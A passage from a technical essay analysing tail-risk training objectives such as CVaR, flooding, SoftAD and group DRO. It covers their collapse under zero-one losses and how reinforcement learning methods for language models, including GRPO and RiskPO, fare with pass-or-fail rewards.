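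In an ensemble, the first network's errors can determine how much weight each example gets when training the next network. If the first network makes no training mistakes, exponential weighting leaves all examples with equal weight, and the next network gets ordinary training. In the LPBoost version, every permitted set of weights gives the first network an error of zero, so all of them are equally good solutions to the linear program. The networks may still differ because of random initialization, but they aren't trained to make up for each other's weaknesses.

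Held-out data is still necessary to choose the probabilities for the random draw, but choosing them this way does not restore the missing diversity. Training each network for less time helps restore it, if the network still makes some training mistakes to reweight.

### Keeping the loss away from zero

Another response is to change the criterion so that zero loss is no longer its minimum. Flooding, which Ishida and colleagues proposed in 2020, minimizes the distance between the average loss and a threshold θ > 0. Unlike the θ in the CVaR formula, this one is fixed by the user. With step size η and average loss L̄, the update is

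new parameters = old parameters − η · sign(L̄ − θ) · ∇L̄.

This is ordinary gradient descent while the average loss is above the threshold θ. When the average falls below θ, the gradient's sign flips, and training raises the loss until the average returns to θ.

SoftAD, short for softened ascent-descent, applies a gradual version of the switch to each example. It minimizes the average of √((ℓᵢ − θ)² + 1) − 1, and its update is

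new parameters = old parameters − η · (1/n) Σ [(ℓᵢ − θ)/√((ℓᵢ − θ)² + 1)] ∇ℓᵢ.

With θ = 0.1, an example with loss 2.3 gets a factor of 0.91 and one with loss 0.01 gets −0.09. SoftAD therefore lowers the first loss and slightly raises the second. Flooding treats both alike, so if the average loss is 0.08, which is below θ, it raises the loss even on the example with loss 2.3. The SoftAD factor never exceeds 1, which limits the influence of mislabeled examples.

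Both criteria can improve when losses rise, so the earlier results for CVaR and tilted risk do not apply to them. Holland uses this property in Proposition 13, which assumes two labels, an unrestricted model, a margin loss such as the logistic loss, and data that some classifier labels without error. Under these assumptions, each criterion has a threshold at which none of its minimizers has the lowest error rate.

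The proof relies on high thresholds. A classifier without errors has a logistic loss of at most log 2, about 0.693, on every example. Suppose that classifier F gives every person a score of size 10. Its ten mistakes have a loss of about 10 each and its other losses are almost zero, so its average loss is about 1. If the threshold θ equals this average, F minimizes the flooding criterion even though it misclassifies the whole minority, while the average loss of every error-free classifier is at least 0.3 below θ.

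For SoftAD, Holland takes an error-free classifier, reverses all its predictions and gives each a score of size 1, so every loss is log(1 + e), about 1.31. If θ is set to this value, the criterion reaches its minimum of zero, even though the classifier gets every example wrong. The proposition establishes that minimizing these criteria can produce a classifier that doesn't minimize error, but not that such a classifier has a better tail or treats any group better.

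The two criteria differ at lower thresholds. With θ = 0.1, SoftAD is lowest when every loss is exactly 0.1, which means the classifier makes no errors and gives each correct label a probability of about 0.905. Flooding depends only on the average loss. A version of F with a loss of 0.8 on each minority member and 0.022 on everyone else also averages 0.1, so it has the same flooding value as the error-free classifier.

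### Holland's experiments

Holland's image experiments tested CVaR, DRO, tilted risk, flooding and SoftAD on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, FashionMNIST and SVHN. The networks started from random parameters and trained for 250 passes through the data. Choosing settings by validation accuracy always reduced tilted risk to ordinary training.

All five methods had settings with near-perfect training accuracy, and flooding and SoftAD had nearly the same test accuracy as the others. The selected thresholds averaged 0.01 to 0.05 for flooding and 0.01 to 0.19 for SoftAD, depending on the dataset. These averages are far below the levels in the proof of Proposition 13, so the experiments don't test the escape the proposition describes.

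Flooding and SoftAD had a much lower average cross-entropy on the test data, and SoftAD also produced networks with smaller parameters. One would expect less confident predictions to give a lower loss at equal accuracy. Suppose a two-label classifier is wrong on 5% of test examples. If it always gives its predicted label a probability of 0.999, its average cross-entropy is 0.35. If that probability is 0.905 and the mistakes are the same, the average is 0.21.

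This may benefit people who use the predicted probabilities, but it does not benefit those who use only the labels. Because the methods had nearly equal accuracy, their zero-one CVaR was also nearly equal wherever it was below 1. Holland did not measure errors by group and leaves open whether the advantage extends to fairness.

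## Does the same problem arise with pass-or-fail rewards?

The same problem arises if an objective measures tail risk over single answers. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning on answers that a checker marks right or wrong, such as solutions to math problems. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one is one minus the zero-one loss, so tail risk over single answers again depends only on how often the model is right. Tail risk over prompts, based on the model's chance of success on each one, can instead favor a model that does better on hard prompts. Recent methods that bring CVaR into language-model training don't measure tail risk over prompts in this way, although some avoid the problem by using graded rewards.

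### Training on right and wrong answers

Davis and Recht (2025) reduce this kind of training to a short loop in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* The algorithm picks a prompt x, samples M answers from the model, checks them, and moves the model's parameters in the direction

(1/M) Σ Zᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ|x),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y. A positive weight Zᵢ makes an answer more likely, and a negative weight makes it less likely. REINFORCE, the simplest method, uses the reward itself as the weight. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common choice for reasoning models, subtracts the average reward of the M answers and divides by their standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

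Because the model samples its answers, it is a randomized predictor with some success probability p on each prompt. Davis and Recht show that REINFORCE, rejection sampling and GRPO each maximize the average over prompts of an increasing function of p. The function is p for REINFORCE, close to log p for rejection sampling, which trains only on the right answers, and close to 2 arcsin √p for GRPO. With a single prompt, all three functions rank models in the same order. With many prompts, a model expressive enough to reach p = 1 on every prompt maximizes all three averages. The choice of function affects the best attainable model only when doing better on one prompt means doing worse on another, though it can still change the course of training.

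### Where to measure the tail

The expected reward is an average over prompts of an average over answers, as *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) makes explicit. A tail measure can replace either average or apply to both at once. The following derivation uses the zero-one formula for CVaR and does not come from any of the papers on language models. The tail reward here is the average reward over the worst fraction α of cases.

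For the answers to one prompt, the tail reward is

max(0, 1 − (1 − p)/α).

At α = 0.2 this is 0.5 when p is 0.9, and zero for every p up to 0.8. A prompt that the model solves 70% of the time therefore gives no gradient, because the worst fifth of its answers are all wrong and would still be wrong after a small improvement. If training averages this tail reward over prompts, its slope determines how much a small gain in p counts:

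| Success probability p | REINFORCE | Rejection sampling | GRPO | Tail reward within a prompt, α = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 3.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 5 |

Tail risk within each prompt therefore puts all its weight on prompts the model already solves more than 80% of the time. This makes the model more reliable on those prompts but doesn't improve it on the hard ones.

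Another option is to pool the answers to all prompts and take the worst fraction α of the pool. A random answer from the pool is right with probability s, the average of p over prompts, so the tail reward is max(0, 1 − (1 − s)/α). This is the zero-one collapse again, and the reward saturates at zero when s is 1 − α or less.

The remaining option is to compute p for every prompt and average the lowest fraction α of these probabilities. They can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so s doesn't determine that average. Suppose there are ten prompts, eight easier and two harder.

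| | Model J | Model K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p on each easier prompt | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| p on each harder prompt | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Average reward | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Tail reward within each prompt, averaged | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Tail reward over pooled answers | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Tail reward between prompts | 0.10 | 0.45 |

At α = 0.2, only tail risk between prompts selects K. This measure corresponds to the expected-loss CVaR of an ensemble, and pooled tail risk corresponds to realized CVaR.

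Random guessing can score best, as it can with expected-loss CVaR. If all ten prompts are yes-or-no questions, guessing has a tail reward of 0.5, higher than either model's. Tail-risk training also reduces to ordinary training again if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

Estimating p is also difficult. With one sampled answer per prompt, each estimate is 0 or 1 and the objective is the same as the pooled one. With a few answers, the prompts with the lowest estimates include many whose sampled answers happened to fail more often than p implies. If the true p is 0.5 on every prompt, the tail reward between prompts is 0.5, but over a large set of prompts, estimates from four answers per prompt give 0.17 on average, and estimates from eight give 0.26.

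### Bundles of questions

*RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies a tail measure to training on right and wrong answers. It argues that maximizing the average reward strengthens what the model already does well and neglects hard problems. Its objective weights the worst 20% of outcomes by 1.5, the next 60% by 1 and the best 20% by 0. Because a binary reward for one question carries little information, the method adds up the scores of five questions. For each set of five, the model gives ten answers per question. The algorithm groups these at random into ten bundles, each with one answer to every question. All answers in a bundle share a weight based on the bundle's score, which ranges from 0 to 5.

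Bundling questions reduces saturation. At α = 0.2, the plain tail reward for a single question is zero until s reaches 0.8. With a bundle of five, it is zero only until s reaches about 0.275, where the chance of getting all five wrong falls to 20%. For the weighted objective that Ren and colleagues use, bundling lowers the threshold from 0.2 to about 0.04.

The collapse remains, however, if the questions are independent random draws from the dataset. The paper does not contain this derivation either. Each of the five draws is then answered correctly with probability s, independently of the others, so any tail measure of the bundle's score depends only on s. The expected gradient collapses in the same way. Getting one question right raises the bundle's score by one, and the average effect of this on the weight depends only on the other four questions, which are independent of it. Every question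 therefore has the same expected effect per unit of p, as in REINFORCE. This argument treats the thresholds between the weights as fixed and ignores the clipping and length normalization in the actual algorithm.

Ren and colleagues say that bundling avoids zero gradients on difficult questions. If all ten answers to a question are wrong, GRPO gives them zero weight, while bundling gives them different weights. But these differences come entirely from the answers to the other four questions in the bundle. They may keep the model's answers more varied, which could help it explore, but they don't indicate which wrong answer was closer to being right.

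In the reported results, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 46.65% over six hard math benchmarks after RiskPO, against 40.41% after GRPO and 43.87% after DAPO, an improved version of GRPO. Two of the six benchmarks have only 30 problems each, and a difference of three problems in total on those two accounts for 60% of the lead over DAPO. On two easier benchmarks, RiskPO averaged 68.25%, GRPO 66.55% and DAPO 67.75%. Without bundles, RiskPO fell to 65.80%, below GRPO, and with bundles of ten it scored 66.65%.

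These gains don't show that the tail objective favored hard questions. Ren and colleagues report that the average training reward was almost the same under GRPO and RiskPO, but the tail measures were clearly higher under RiskPO. For bundles of independent questions, equal averages would imply equal tails, so the gap must come from small differences in the average or from how they computed the tails. They use "collapse" to mean entropy collapse, in which a model's answers lose their variety early in training, and do not discuss the zero-one collapse.

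Their gradient theorem also assumes that the reward has a continuous distribution with positive density at the thresholds. Neither a single reward nor a bundle score, which takes six values, meets this condition.

### Graded rewards

A graded reward avoids the collapse directly. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) use sentiment and toxicity scores as rewards to train GPT-2 and GPT-J to continue movie reviews positively and online comments without toxicity. They pool the outputs for all prompts and maximize the average return over the worst fraction. They start with whole batches and gradually restrict training to the worst part of each, so that the model also learns from good outputs.

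In the reported results for GPT-2, risk-averse training scored higher than ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), especially on the most negative or toxic prompts. In one example, the opening of a review scored −2.99, and its continuation scored −1.50 after RLHF and 0.69 after risk-averse training. This example is illustrative, since it was chosen from the worst prompts.

Their case for CVaR depends on scoring harmfulness by degree. They object that limiting average harmfulness lets very good outputs offset bad ones and doesn't limit the probability of a toxic output. If outputs were scored only as toxic or not toxic, the average would equal that probability, and pooled CVaR would add nothing.

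*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model for a range of tail sizes, so a user can choose α when using the model. A medical service could choose a small α and a creative-writing tool a larger one. The objective takes CVaR over the answers to each prompt and then averages over prompts. A small network predicts the threshold θ for each prompt and α, and another network converts α into a mixture of learned parameter changes. This method controlled risk more reliably than writing α into the prompt.

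They tested models from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found performance comparable to training a separate model for each α. They also proved that, under their assumptions, the shortfall at values of α between those used in training is at most ε + 2Lh, where ε is the largest shortfall at the trained values, h is the widest gap between them and L is a constant.

Liu and colleagues say the earlier risk-averse method also takes CVaR within each prompt, but Chaudhary and colleagues' formula pools the prompts. When prompts are pooled, a few dangerous ones can make up the entire tail, whereas taking CVaR within each prompt includes every prompt's worst answers, even when those answers are harmless.

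With pass-or-fail rewards, Liu and colleagues' method would have the blind spot derived above for prompts with p up to 1 − α. Their reward also includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. This penalty differs between answers, so the total reward would not be strictly binary. But if the penalty is small, the tail for such a prompt contains only wrong answers, and only the penalty affects training on that prompt. Both papers motivate CVaR by rare harmful outputs, not by the zero-one collapse.

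CVaR also does little to find rare failures. If a model fails on a prompt once in 1,000 answers, CVaR at α = 0.2 multiplies the gradient by five, but a failure still appears only about once in 1,000 samples. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) train a second language model to produce low-reward outputs, then lower the probability of those outputs in the main model. They tested this on one prompt with outputs of at most two tokens, which let them calculate the probability of offensive outputs exactly. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered this probability quickly and then made little progress, while their method kept lowering it with almost the same average reward.

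### Giving hard prompts more weight

Methods that weight prompts by difficulty are closer to tail risk between prompts. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) sort prompts into groups by pass@8, which is how often at least one of eight answers has been right. Their Prompt-GDRO method gives more weight to groups with a higher loss, approximating Group DRO. A separate method, Rollout-GDRO, keeps the weights equal but samples more answers for some groups than for others. The table shows pass@8 on math and science benchmarks, in percent.

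| Model size | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 50.74 | 55.68 | 56.14 |
| 4 billion | 56.31 | 63.70 | 62.27 |
| 8 billion | 62.04 | 67.60 | 67.75 |

Changing only the number of samples worked about as well as reweighting the groups, so these gains are weak evidence for the worst-group objective itself. In a separate test on the MATH benchmark, Prompt-GDRO raised the worst group's single-answer success rate from 33.9% to 39.6%.

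Prompt-GDRO's loss, however, is the GRPO training loss plus a penalty for moving away from the original model, rather than the failure rate. GRPO subtracts the average reward within each prompt, so before the first update on a batch, the GRPO part averages zero for both solved and unsolved prompts. Panaganti and colleagues found that, early in training, the weights favored prompts the model was beginning to solve over the many unsolved ones. This may be an efficient way to learn, but it doesn't protect the worst group. When groups are based on success, their members also change as the model improves. The group with pass@8 below 10% has low success by definition, so progress has to be measured on fixed groups, such as subjects.

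Researchers have also applied group DRO to RLHF. *TPO* (2026) points out that this approach keeps the distribution within each group fixed, as structural DRO does, and so doesn't account for shifts in prompts or preferences inside a group.

*F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule that needs no adversary, multiplying the GRPO weights for a prompt by (1 − the share of right answers)^γ. With γ = 1 and many answers per prompt, a small gain in p, the chance of a right answer, counts nine times as much at p = 0.1 as at p = 0.9, whereas GRPO weights the two equally. On math problems, the rule raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average chance of at least one right answer in 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3%. This measure is sensitive to small gains on the hardest prompts, because raising p from zero to 1% on a prompt raises its score from zero to 92%.

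No weighting helps with prompts on which the model never succeeds during training. With eight answers per prompt and p = 0.01, all eight are wrong 92% of the time, and GRPO then learns nothing from them. More generally, Davis and Recht point out that training on right answers can't make progress if neither the model nor its developers can produce one.
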